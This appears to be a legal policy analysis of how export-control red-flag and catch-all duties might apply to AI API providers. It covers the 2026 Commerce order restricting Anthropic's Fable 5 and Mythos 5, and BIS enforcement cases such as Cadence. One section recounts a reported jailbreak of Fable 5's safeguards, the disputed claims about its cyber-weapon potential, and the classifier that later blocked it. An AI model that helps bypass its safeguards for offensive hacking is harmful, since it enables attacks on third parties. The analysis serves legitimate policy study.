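| What the seller has | United States, section 744.4 | European Union, Article 4 | United Kingdom, article 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 30 per cent suspicion | No licence needed, though BIS expects the seller to resolve the red flag | Probably no duty to notify, unless national law adds one | No sale unless reasonable enquiries satisfy the seller that the valve is not for weapons |
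| A 90 per cent belief | Licence needed | Probably a duty to notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence | No sale without a licence, unless enquiries remove the suspicion |
| A government letter requiring a licence | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |

How catch-all rules apply can depend as much on location as on the facts of the case. According to *NTE 2021/12* (2021), a British government notice to exporters, the EU regulation applies directly in Northern Ireland.

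The British Order sets no probability threshold for suspicion. In *R v Da Silva* (2006), a money-laundering case, the Court of Appeal described suspicion as thinking that there is a "more than fanciful" possibility that the relevant facts exist. If a court read the export rule the same way, an account with a 49 per cent chance of misuse would clearly qualify, and one with a 0.9 per cent chance might too. The provider in the earlier example had 10,095 accounts at 0.9 per cent. The British test would make providers investigate flags that the US rules let them ignore, but it could also require more enquiries than they can handle.

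British rules cover some services as well. The 2022 guidance *End-use controls applying to WMD-related items, including technical help* defines technical assistance as technical support for making, testing or repairing things, or "any other technical service". A model's advice on repairing a centrifuge could fit those words, although the drafters were presumably thinking of human engineers. The guidance tells anyone who suspects a weapons purpose to notify the government and apply for a licence. It exempts software and technology in the public domain.

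For less extreme harms, British controls apply only when the exporter is more certain of the risk or the government has informed it. Under *Military end-use controls*, guidance last updated in May 2026, an exporter has to contact the authorities when it is "aware" that unlisted items may go into military equipment in an embargoed country. A wider control on items for foreign armies, police and intelligence services applies only after the government has informed the exporter. According to *Sanctions End-Use Controls*, the same is true of a newer control on goods that might reach sanctioned countries. Bird & Bird's *New EU Export Controls* explains that the EU's catch-all for items on national control lists also applies only after the authorities have informed the exporter, and requires no due diligence.

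A duty for API providers could follow the same pattern. A provider might have to ask questions if it only suspected that a customer's work involved a biological weapon, while for ordinary military work it could wait until a government named the customer.

### Forbidden uses instead of forbidden prompts

An API provider can control misuse with a list of forbidden prompts, such as requests for nerve agent recipes. This resembles the Commerce Control List, because the provider considers what the customer requests but not why. Under an approach modeled on Part 744, the provider would instead keep a list of forbidden uses. It would answer ordinary requests unless it knew that the customer had a forbidden purpose, in which case it would refuse even requests that looked harmless.

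Suppose a customer asks how to keep a chemical reaction from overheating when production moves from a flask to a factory vessel. Makers of paint, pesticides and nerve agents all need to know this, so no sensible list of forbidden prompts would include it. If weapon makers are as likely to ask the question as other chemists are, it doesn't change the probability that the customer intends misuse.

A list of uses would allow the question too, unless something else revealed the customer's purpose. If the customer had written a day earlier that the vessel was for a nerve agent, the answer would be restricted because of its use, like the valve for the weapons plant. The provider would have to refuse, even though any engineering textbook contains the information. To do so, the provider must connect the two requests, which is difficult if it has deleted the first or the customer has switched accounts.

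A request for the nerve agent recipe itself is different, because a nerve agent has very few legitimate uses. The provider can learn most of what it needs to know from the content of the request, so banning such prompts works well. British guidance similarly tells exporters to consider what an item can do as well as what the buyer says it is for.

A customer who wants a vulnerability scan sends a web address and asks the model to find weaknesses in the site. The site owner's staff and a criminal could send the same request. A rule against "breaking into systems without the owner's consent" states the forbidden use clearly, but nothing in the request shows whether the owner has consented.

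The provider could ask the customer to place a short code on the website, which only someone who controls the site should be able to do. An outside tester could have the client place it. This would settle many cases with little effort, though a criminal who had already taken over the site could pass the check. The check would also fail if the customer removed the site's address and pasted in only its software code. Part 744 would rarely forbid the scan, because none of its rules covers ordinary hacking, but it might if the customer were, say, a Chinese military-intelligence unit.

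If a military supplier asks for an English translation of a repair manual for an armoured vehicle, the provider can see that the work concerns military equipment, but that alone doesn't make it forbidden. A supplier to the Polish army would raise no problem under the rules described here. Even if the provider knew that the manual was for a Chinese armoured vehicle plant, section 744.6 would probably not apply, because it does not cover ordinary military users.

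If the manual were for a Chinese ballistic missile, the translation could help maintain the missile, and the provider would probably need a licence. The model would do the same work in each case. A rule against translating military manuals would block the Polish supplier. To comply with a rule against particular uses, the provider would have to identify the weapon and the country.

The provider may not know who wants the translation, especially if the manual arrives through another company's app. The text shows what the vehicle is and perhaps which army uses it, but the reader could be a mechanic, a museum curator or a journalist.

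## Whether access to a model is an export

Section 744.6 covers services, but most of the other catch-all rules apply only when someone exports an item. If selling access to a model counts as an export, those rules already bind API providers, and a red flag on an account matters in the same way as one on an order for valves. If it doesn't, a legislature would have to pass a new law to get the same result.

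An API provider could be exporting the model's weights, the answers the model generates, or access to the running model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers these separately because export law fits some much better than others.

### Weights that never leave the server

Weights are the easiest to treat as an export, because anyone with the files and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. The Biden administration put the weights of certain advanced models on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration never enforced that entry, and BIS has since removed it. An American company that sent unpublished weights to a foreign partner today would probably need a licence only if the partner was in an embargoed country or the company knew of a forbidden end use or user.

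API customers never receive the weights, so an export control on the weights would not affect ordinary customers. Rozenshtein points out that it would instead affect the provider's foreign employees, because letting them work with the weights could be a deemed export. Some of these employees may be the people who would fix a flaw in the model's safeguards.

### Using a model without receiving it

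Reddie (2026) argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that an API provides a capability across the border while the technology stays in the country. Export law is hard to apply here because it depends on an item moving or someone revealing a secret.

A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person, and a release has to reveal that technology or code. BIS explained in 2016 that a theoretical chance of access is not a release, and that a foreign person who sees an item briefly does not necessarily learn the technology inside it. An airline passenger, for example, does not receive the technology for making jet engines. A Harvard Law Review blog post argues that an API customer is in much the same position, because the customer gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

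The government could reply that customers can copy a model through distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of prompts and training their own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review compares this to reverse engineering object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes recover source code from object code, yet the EAR does not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

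The comparison helps API providers only with foreigners inside the country, because sending object code abroad can still be an export of software. Distillation is a real risk, as shown by the 24,000 accounts that Anthropic traced to three Chinese companies. That risk is a reason to restrict customers who are copying the model, but it doesn't mean that a foreign customer who asks a few questions has received the model's technology.

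BIS had already considered older kinds of remote computing in three advisory opinions, which are written replies to companies' questions. The January 2009 opinion concerned companies that rented out computing capacity. BIS decided that this service was not subject to the EAR provided that the company did not export controlled software or technology, as the lawyer DeButts (2014) summarises the condition.

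Under the January 2011 opinion, a cloud company did not need deemed export licences for foreign administrators who might see customers' controlled data, because the company was not the exporter of that data.

The opinion closest to the case of a model API dates from November 2014, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) answered a question about online stores whose customers use all of a program's features in the cloud without downloading it. The bureau concluded, in DeButts' words, that access to controlled software "for use only in the cloud" is not an export of that software to the user. On that reasoning, a foreigner could use a model remotely even if sending the model itself abroad required a licence.

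BIS wrote these opinions about particular facts and could change its position. However, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that companies have relied on them widely and that they are still on BIS's website.

Congress has considered giving BIS power over remote access. Rozenshtein explains that the House of Representatives thought a new law was needed because export controls had not traditionally applied to foreigners using American software over the internet. The same gap let a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips rent time on them in another country.

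The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate referred it to its banking committee, where it remained in August, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. If it became law, BIS would have authority to regulate remote access but would still have to write the rules.

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a US Congress bill, defines remote access as access "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis" to an item under US jurisdiction. Those words presumably describe the company that provides the access, since a user is unlikely to reach a server through negligence. If so, BIS could write rules that punish carelessness, which the EAR's definition of knowledge excludes. An API provider whose abuse team missed an obvious pattern might then be liable even if nobody at the company suspected anything.

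Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that BIS does not yet have this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency may already have.

### Answers as controlled technology

A model's answers reach the customer whether or not the model itself does. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that some of these answers are already controlled exports. The EAR defines "technology" by what the information is for, such as developing or producing a controlled item. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on weapons, define "technical data" similarly. Neither definition depends on whether a person or a machine wrote the information, so a missile guidance design could be controlled even if a model generated it.

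Under the EAR, the exporter is the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" the sending of the item. The foreign customer cannot be the exporter because it receives the information. Just Security concludes that the provider is the exporter, at least when the same company develops and runs the model, because the provider decides who may use the model and what safeguards it has.

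Because civil liability for unlicensed exports is strict, a provider could be liable for a controlled answer even if the customer used a jailbreak to get it. The customer's nationality and location matter too, because the same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada and be forbidden for a Russian in Russia.

The Law Reform Institute, whose work the article draws on, tested whether models can produce such answers. Without using jailbreaks, it asked publicly available models from four leading US developers plain questions about several kinds of military equipment on the ITAR's control list. An expert judged the results, having previously analysed for the State Department whether items fell under the ITAR. Every model gave information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category.

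The tests show that the problem exists but not how common it is. The institute did not build anything to check whether the information was correct, and it kept the categories secret to avoid helping anyone get around the rules, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests. The judgments were about the ITAR, not the EAR, and the State Department did not make them.

Much of the information a model can provide comes from public sources, and both the EAR and the ITAR exclude public information. The EAR exclusion covers "published" information, meaning information available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. The ITAR exclusion is narrower and depends on how the information became public, for example through bookshops or libraries.

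Just Security argues that these exclusions would not protect every answer. A model can work out something that nobody has published, or combine scattered facts into new instructions. An answer to one customer is also not itself a publication. The argument is strongest for new information. When every fact in an answer is already public, it is harder to identify what the provider has revealed, even if the answer saves the customer months of work.

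The word "required" in the EAR also limits the argument. Many entries on the control list cover only technology required for an item, and the EAR defines required technology as the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level of performance. Such an entry might cover the exact process for making a turbine blade that survives a controlled temperature, but it usually wouldn't cover a general account of how jet engines stay cool.

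The provider could also cite the 2011 opinion, under which a cloud company is not the exporter of its customers' data. But those customers had put the data on the servers themselves, whereas here the technology comes from the provider's model in response to a customer's question. Just Security's view of who the exporter is therefore seems better.

If it is right, the result would be much harsher than a red flag duty. Suppose a provider answers 100 million requests a day from foreign users, and 1 answer in 10 million contains technology that needs a licence for that user. The provider would commit ten violations a day, or 3,650 a year, possibly without any customer showing a red flag. Investigating suspicious accounts would not prevent them, because an honest engineering student could receive a controlled answer.

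A Just Security article argues that providers probably could not check answers reliably, since classifying one piece of technology can take an expert hours. Banning every topic the rules touch would make the models much less useful. The article therefore calls for government guidance that focuses on the most sensitive technologies and does not require perfect compliance.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

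The government first applied export controls to model access in June 2026, without clearly relying on the argument about answers. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

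On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that took effect immediately. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its requirement that Anthropic get a licence before exporting, reexporting or transferring either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person "wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

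The term "foreign person" excludes US citizens and permanent residents but includes an engineer working in California on a temporary visa. The order therefore applied to some of Anthropic's staff as well as its customers abroad.

Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Lutnick described such a risk involving China, Russia and other countries of concern. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the power over emerging technologies.

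Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as requests arrived, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. HSF Kramer (2026) notes that Anthropic later updated its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. Few API providers had needed this information before. A business customer's account does not show the nationality of the employee who sends a prompt, let alone the nationality of someone using the customer's app.

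### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Both sides agree that the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They disagree about how serious the bypass was and how Anthropic responded.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak. In the account Rozenshtein quotes, Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He wrote that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more powerful model's full hacking abilities (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

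Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gave a very different account. It described a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and said the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials had given no details in their first call and had asked Anthropic to withdraw the model within 90 minutes. The source denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything.

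On 30 June, after reviewing the Amazon report with the government, Anthropic added that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The company said every other model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could produce the same demonstration. Several less capable models could also find the vulnerabilities.

If those tests are right, the report did not show that the jailbreak gave attackers anything new. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, and the government has published no competing tests. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking for the restrictions to end. None of this rules out a more serious jailbreak among the other companies officials mentioned.

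In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked about BIS's own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government has not shown publicly how the jailbreak created a risk of military-intelligence use, though it may have had intelligence about foreign users that it could not disclose.

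Besides the jailbreak, officials were concerned that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). These partners reportedly included a South Korean telecommunications company. This is a more familiar export control problem, because it concerns whether a particular customer might pass the capability on.

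### The exemption and the withdrawal

Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter that removed the licence requirement for giving Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Anthropic's foreign employees could also use it again. Semafor reports that the list has more than 100 organisations, all American. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and the restrictions on Fable 5 remained.

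As a result, for a while selected users could access the model with fewer safeguards, but nobody outside the company could access the one with more. That makes sense if officials trusted the listed organisations more than they trusted the safeguards. The arrangement resembles export licensing, in which the government approves the buyer instead of relying on the seller to notice a bad one.

On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

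Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report for Reuters that, as part of the withdrawal of the licence requirement, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to tell the government about malicious activity. The company also promised to detect and address security risks proactively, according to DW. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

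Anthropic's commitments in *Redeploying Fable 5* include giving government testers early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. The company also promised to quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse and to notify the relevant officials.

These commitments come closer to a red flag duty than the original order did. The order restricted users by nationality, so it cut off Canadian lawyers, and it would have let American criminals keep their access if Anthropic had been able to tell which users were American. Under the commitments, Anthropic has to look for signs of misuse and act on them, whoever the user is. It also has to report some of what it finds, which BIS's guidance does not generally require of an exporter that drops a suspicious sale. But the commitments bind only Anthropic, and the public has no precise definition of "malicious activity"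 for judging whether it complies.

### Was the order lawful?

Legion LegalTech, which makes litigation software, sued the government on 23 June in a federal court in Washington. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. It also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some sanctions.

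Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so no court ruled on any of this. One of its lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

Rozenshtein's view was the most favorable to the government. Writing on 15 June, before the letter's text was public, he called the legal framework plausible on its face because some answers might be controlled technology. To justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block the dangerous answers, which was in dispute.

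That defence looked weaker once the text was available. Harvard Law Review points out that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not mention individual answers or any controlled items they might help someone develop. Answers that the models had not yet given were at most a potential release, and BIS had explained in 2016 that potential access does not count as a release.

The blog also considers whether Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published software, since so many people had used Fable 5. That argument is hard to reconcile with the company's best point, that giving customers access does not hand over the model. If that is right, giving access to millions of customers would not seem to publish it either.

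Mayer Brown says the facts give the government some support, because the models' reported hacking abilities made a risk of military-intelligence use believable. But section 744.22 covers particular countries and users, and Lutnick used it to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide, which the firm calls unprecedented. The firm also says the order was the first time Commerce had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology.

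Four members of Congress, two from each party, also raised doubts about procedure in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice process for emerging technologies and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard. Kessler later confirmed the order had not gone through interagency review and said none was required.

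The claim that access is an export was the weakest part of the government's case. It conflicted with BIS's own opinions, and the letter did not explain why they no longer applied. A court might still have deferred to the government on national security, and companies have unusually little room to challenge export decisions because the 2018 Act exempts those decisions from most of the ordinary rules for judicial review of agencies.

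An API provider has to plan for both possibilities. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools" at its disposal to limit the spread of models. A provider that relied on the 2014 opinion alone would therefore be taking a risk. A stable red flag duty would need a firmer legal basis than a letter that BIS can withdraw after eighteen days.

### Why the November rule covers chips

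BIS addressed remote access again in its rule of 19 November 2026, but this time it regulated computing power. It avoided the question of whether remote use is an export by attaching the new requirement to the chips, since shipping chips to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, is clearly an export.

The licence requirement in the new section 744.24 depends on how much computing power the data centre supplies to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's operations per second with the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

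BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance their workloads as if they were one. An operator therefore cannot stay below the threshold by dividing the work among several buildings.

The duties to check customers fall on the companies that make, export and operate the chips. An exporter must find out whom the data centre will serve, and the data centre must find out who rents its machines. BIS specifies that their due diligence must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by persons in the countries concerned. Foreign foundries, which make chips for other companies, must also check their customers.

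The data centre still has a duty after the chips are delivered. If it bought them for European customers and later begins providing significant computing power to a Chinese company, it needs a licence for the change. A data centre that was already serving such companies has 90 days from the rule's effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. Commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop, are exempt.

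A data centre in Texas that bought its chips in the United States appears to fall outside the new section even if it rents them to a Chinese company, because the chips have not left the country. For the same reason, the section would not cover most of the requests that American API providers answer on servers in the United States.

The rule's purpose also explains its focus on computing power. BIS wants to stop companies from countries of concern using American chips to train and run their own advanced models. A company that rents chips can run any model without safeguards, whereas an API customer uses a model controlled by the provider, which can refuse a request or close the account.

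Access to a model can still overlap with access to computing power. Suppose an API provider runs its model in a data centre in Singapore, and a large Chinese company sends it enough requests to keep a thousand advanced chips busy. The customer has bought answers, but the data centre's computing power was used to produce them. BIS describes the rule as covering "direct or indirect access" to computing power, which could include this arrangement. If so, the data centre's operator would have to learn about the API provider's customers, although its own contract is only with the provider.

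## How red flag duties have been enforced

The high-probability standard has been in the EAR since the 1990s, but BIS has seldom relied on it openly. A December 2024 Senate report criticised BIS for never bringing "significant penalties" against companies that knew a violation was highly probable, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Could Soon Make More Use of High-Probability Knowledge Standard, Advisers Say*. BIS has used the standard's wording in at least three settlements since August 2024, with TE Connectivity, Alpha and Omega Semiconductor, and Cadence. Because all three companies settled, no judge ruled on how much evidence the standard requires.

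### The signs inside Cadence

Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company, sells software and hardware for designing chips. In February 2015, BIS put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List for using American parts to build the TianHe supercomputers, which BIS believed supported work on nuclear explosives. Cadence then needed a licence to sell the university anything subject to the EAR. But Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying Central South CAD Center (CSCC), which was the university under another name. BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* counts 56 sales and loans to CSCC between 2015 and 2020, worth $45.3 million.

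The sales team had the clearest evidence. In May 2015, a manager told colleagues to write "CSCC" in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese, because the subject was "too sensitive". When CSCC's staff attended training abroad, the team prepared invitation letters that named the university. The customer database listed CSCC at 54 Beiya Road, which does not exist, while the university's campus includes 54 Deya Road.

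Other staff had other information about CSCC. Technicians installed the hardware on the campus, which one of them described as a "military based campus". The finance department had reviewed CSCC's credit since 2011 without seeing its accounts. In April 2020, a credit manager reported that there was "literally nothing about them in English", and a colleague had found nothing in Chinese either. Cadence exported another $15.6 million of goods to CSCC after that exchange. In 2016, the vice president for the Asia Pacific region told another executive that CSCC designed for the TianHe supercomputer, the project that had put the university on the list, and he later approved two of the sales.

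Until 2019, Cadence had one export control officer. On the day BIS listed the university, the officer told staff by email that sales to it would need licences, and later trained several of the salespeople to report red flags. The *Plea Agreement* (2025) from the Justice Department (DOJ) describes how some of them hid the connection from colleagues. In October 2019, for example, a sales director had an email about Chinese customers recalled and replaced with a version that did not mention the People's Liberation Army. Almost half of one account executive's 2020 pay was commissions that may have come from CSCC.

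Compliance staff found the link in 2020, when a change to BIS's military end-user rule led them to review Chinese customers. They could find no public record of CSCC, but Cadence's own files listed contacts with university email addresses and equipment on the campus. Checking names against the Entity List would not have helped, because BIS did not add CSCC until June 2022.

### What the assurances were worth

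In January 2019, Cadence asked CSCC for a letter confirming that no prohibited user or use was involved. It kept supplying CSCC for another twenty months.

After dropping CSCC in September 2020, Cadence agreed to transfer its contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer. This time Cadence checked more, confirming that Phytium was a separate legal entity and shared no addresses with the university. Phytium also signed a certificate saying that its products would not support military items and that nobody employed by a listed organisation would use Cadence's products unlawfully.

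But the head of CSCC had already written that CSCC was "effectively" Phytium, and Cadence's senior executives had circulated the message. Phytium also paid nothing for the contracts. Cadence had checked whether Phytium existed as a separate company, but the problem was that the same people would be using the software.

Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action* (2025) concludes that a customer's own certificate cannot overcome red flags without further checks. This also applies to the statement Northmoor signed in the earlier example.

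The case is much less helpful for determining where "high probability" begins. Cadence pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that required knowing and wilful conduct, and some of its employees plainly knew who the customer was, which would have satisfied almost any knowledge standard.

BIS's order also refers to "awareness of circumstances that should have prompted further due diligence". That phrase could cover a seller who was merely careless, which the EAR definition does not. It may just be poor drafting, since the individual charges use the proper definition. Still, a company that is settling has little reason to argue over one phrase, and Hughes Hubbard & Reed expects BIS to want other companies to study the facts of the case. BIS could therefore introduce a lower standard through settlements, without the public comments that stopped its 2004 proposal.

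### How the $140 million was made up

BIS set a civil penalty of $95.312 million. Duffy, Lenzner and colleagues say in *DOJ and BIS Flex Enforcement Priorities* that this appears to be the legal maximum of twice the value of the sales. Twice the value of the 56 CSCC deals is $90.6 million, so the other five charges presumably account for the remaining $4.7 million.

The maximum criminal fine was also $90.6 million, which DOJ cut by 20 per cent for cooperation and improvements to compliance, to $72.489 million. BIS and DOJ then each credited Cadence for part of what it paid the other. Cadence ended up paying three amounts:

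- $47.656 million to BIS
- $47.656 million as a criminal fine
- $45.305 million in forfeiture, equal to the value of the CSCC deals.

Cadence agreed to pay a total of $140.617 million, about 3.1 times the value of those deals. DOJ's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* lists the company's failure to report the violations voluntarily as one of the factors behind the outcome.

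Duffy and colleagues question why the American parent had to plead guilty. The documents attribute the criminal conduct to employees of the Chinese subsidiary and hardly explain why the subsidiary counted as the parent's agent. This objection is strongest for the sales to CSCC, which local staff concealed, and weaker for the transfer to Phytium, because executives at the parent had seen the message linking the two companies.

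### Two smaller settlements

The $5.8 million settlement described earlier, over unlisted goods, was with TE Connectivity, which makes wires, connectors and sensors. The company disclosed the shipments itself, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Fines US Business for Illegal Exports to Chinese Research Groups* (2024).

BIS's *Proposed Charging Letter* says a sales director in China told staff in 2012 to refer to certain military customers by number, so that compliance staff in the United States would not recognise them. Distributors put other companies' names on end-use certificates. To get orders through faster, they also did this for some lawful customers, reusing names that TE had already approved.

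BIS based 54 of its 79 charges on high probability. The other 25 concerned a different part of TE and did not allege knowledge. That part's Hong Kong distributor had hidden most of the sales to a Chinese aerodynamics centre, but BIS said TE "should have known" about the centre because its name appeared in distributors' reports. Here BIS distinguished carelessness from knowledge, as the definition requires. Two of the 25 shipments went to a listed university that TE's screening missed because the distributor had written its name slightly differently.

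The Alpha and Omega case had even less to do with red flags, because the company knew who its customer was. BIS's *Order Relating to Alpha and Omega Semiconductor Incorporated* concerns fifteen shipments of sample power chips and accessories to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, in 2019. In June of that year, Alpha and Omega's lawyers told it that anything sent to Huawei from the United States needed a licence, even if it was made elsewhere. The company did not pass this advice on to its employees, who made eleven more shipments.

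BIS charged those eleven violations as knowing and the earlier four as plain breaches. The company paid $4.25 million. Michael Huneke, a trade lawyer, said on his podcast that this was not an enforcement action based on high probability, but that BIS might be preparing to bring one. The Cadence settlement soon followed.

Together, the three cases contain 155 charges, of which 123 use the high-probability wording. BIS needed to prove knowledge for only seven of them. Selling to a company on the Entity List without a licence is a violation whatever the seller knew, so BIS could have charged most of the shipments without alleging knowledge. The seven charges that required it covered five shipments of TE wire for drones, worth $34,508.60 in all, and Cadence's completed and attempted transfers to Phytium. Even in those cases, staff had more than a suspicion, since TE's salespeople had promoted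 its products for use in drones and Cadence employees had described CSCC and Phytium as the same customer.

A regulator enforcing a misuse duty against API providers would usually have no such list to rely on. If the duty depended on knowledge, the regulator would have to prove the provider's knowledge in every case. BIS's recent settlements offer little evidence that a regulator could do this against a provider that denied the charge and had no incriminating emails.

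### Penalties in 2026

BIS announced two large corporate settlements in the first half of 2026. In February, Applied Materials, which makes chip-making equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) says the company shipped machines to South Korea for assembly and then to a Chinese company on the Entity List, without applying for a licence. The announcement describes a plain breach and does not mention ignored red flags.

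Bosch, the German engineering group, agreed in June to pay $36.2 million for selling sensors and software to Huawei. It had ignored warnings for years, but BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026) charges all 109 violations as plain breaches. Bosch knew it was selling to Huawei but thought the rules did not cover its foreign-made sensors, so the warnings were about the law.

One supplier warned Bosch's sensor subsidiary in September 2020 that its products might need a licence. The same month, a compliance employee in the United States asked the subsidiary detailed questions about its production equipment. An executive at the subsidiary replied that the products were unaffected and that he was "looking for every minute I can spare the team". He was relying on mistaken advice from another Bosch compliance employee. In 2021, staff at a Bosch factory relied on the same advice when they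 signed a supplier's certificate, although a colleague had just told them that products made with the supplier's machines could not go to Huawei.

| Company | Charges or conduct | Value of goods | BIS penalty | Penalty compared with value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TE Connectivity, 2024 | 54 based on knowledge, 25 plain breaches | $1.75 million | $5.8 million | 3.3 times |
| Cadence, 2025 | 58 based on knowledge, 3 plain breaches | $45.3 million for the CSCC deals | $95.3 million | 2.1 times |
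| Applied Materials, 2026 | Unlicensed exports to a listed company | $126 million | $252 million | 2 times |
| Bosch, 2026 | 109 plain breaches | $72.4 million | $36.2 million | Half |

Ignoring warnings does not seem to have determined the size of these penalties. Bosch ignored warnings for four years and paid half the value of the sales involved, while Applied Materials paid twice the value of its sales. One likely reason is that Bosch reported itself and cooperated. The law firm Troutman describes penalties after voluntary disclosure as unusual, and they can be small. GlobalFoundries, a chip manufacturer, paid $500,000 over wafers worth $17.1 million, about 3 per cent of their value.

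Similar leniency could matter a great deal to API providers, which often discover misuse only after it has happened. A provider that expected a reduced penalty would have a reason to report a customer it had caught late.

### What BIS can check, and whether penalties deter

BIS takes years to finish these cases. It sent Cadence a subpoena in February 2021 and settled in July 2025. Alpha and Omega paid a settlement in 2025 over shipments made in 2019. An API provider might replace its models and classifiers several times during a case that long. Export Compliance Daily counted only two stand-alone fines between January 2025 and the Alpha and Omega settlement that summer.

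BIS's $191 million budget for the 2024 fiscal year had to cover licensing and rule-writing as well as enforcement, and it was smaller than the Applied Materials penalty alone. In recent years, BIS has made somewhat more than a thousand end-use checks a year to verify that goods are where they should be and are being used as declared. The hypothetical classifier described earlier flagged 10,095 accounts in a single batch, so an agency of this size could not review every flag at even one large provider.

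It could inspect a sample instead. If a provider ignored one flag in ten, a random sample of 30 flagged accounts would include at least one ignored flag about 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). The provider would have to record what it did about each flag. The inspection would show only whether somebody had looked into the flag, and judging the quality of the inquiry would take much longer.

Enforcement cases are a poor guide to whether penalties deter, because companies that obeyed the law for fear of penalties do not appear in them. In June 2023, a manufacturer told Bosch's subsidiary that products containing its parts could not go to Huawei without authorisation. It cited a $300 million penalty BIS had imposed on the hard drive maker Seagate two months earlier. The manufacturer had clearly noticed the penalty, but Bosch's sales to Huawei continued until September 2024.

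Cadence made the discovery when it reviewed its Chinese customers in response to BIS's changes to the military end-user controls. It stopped supplying CSCC five months before BIS sent the subpoena. CSCC's head then complained that other American companies were still doing business with CSCC. A company that obeys the rules may lose sales to competitors that expect not to be caught, even if the legal penalty is large.

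### One account or five thousand requests

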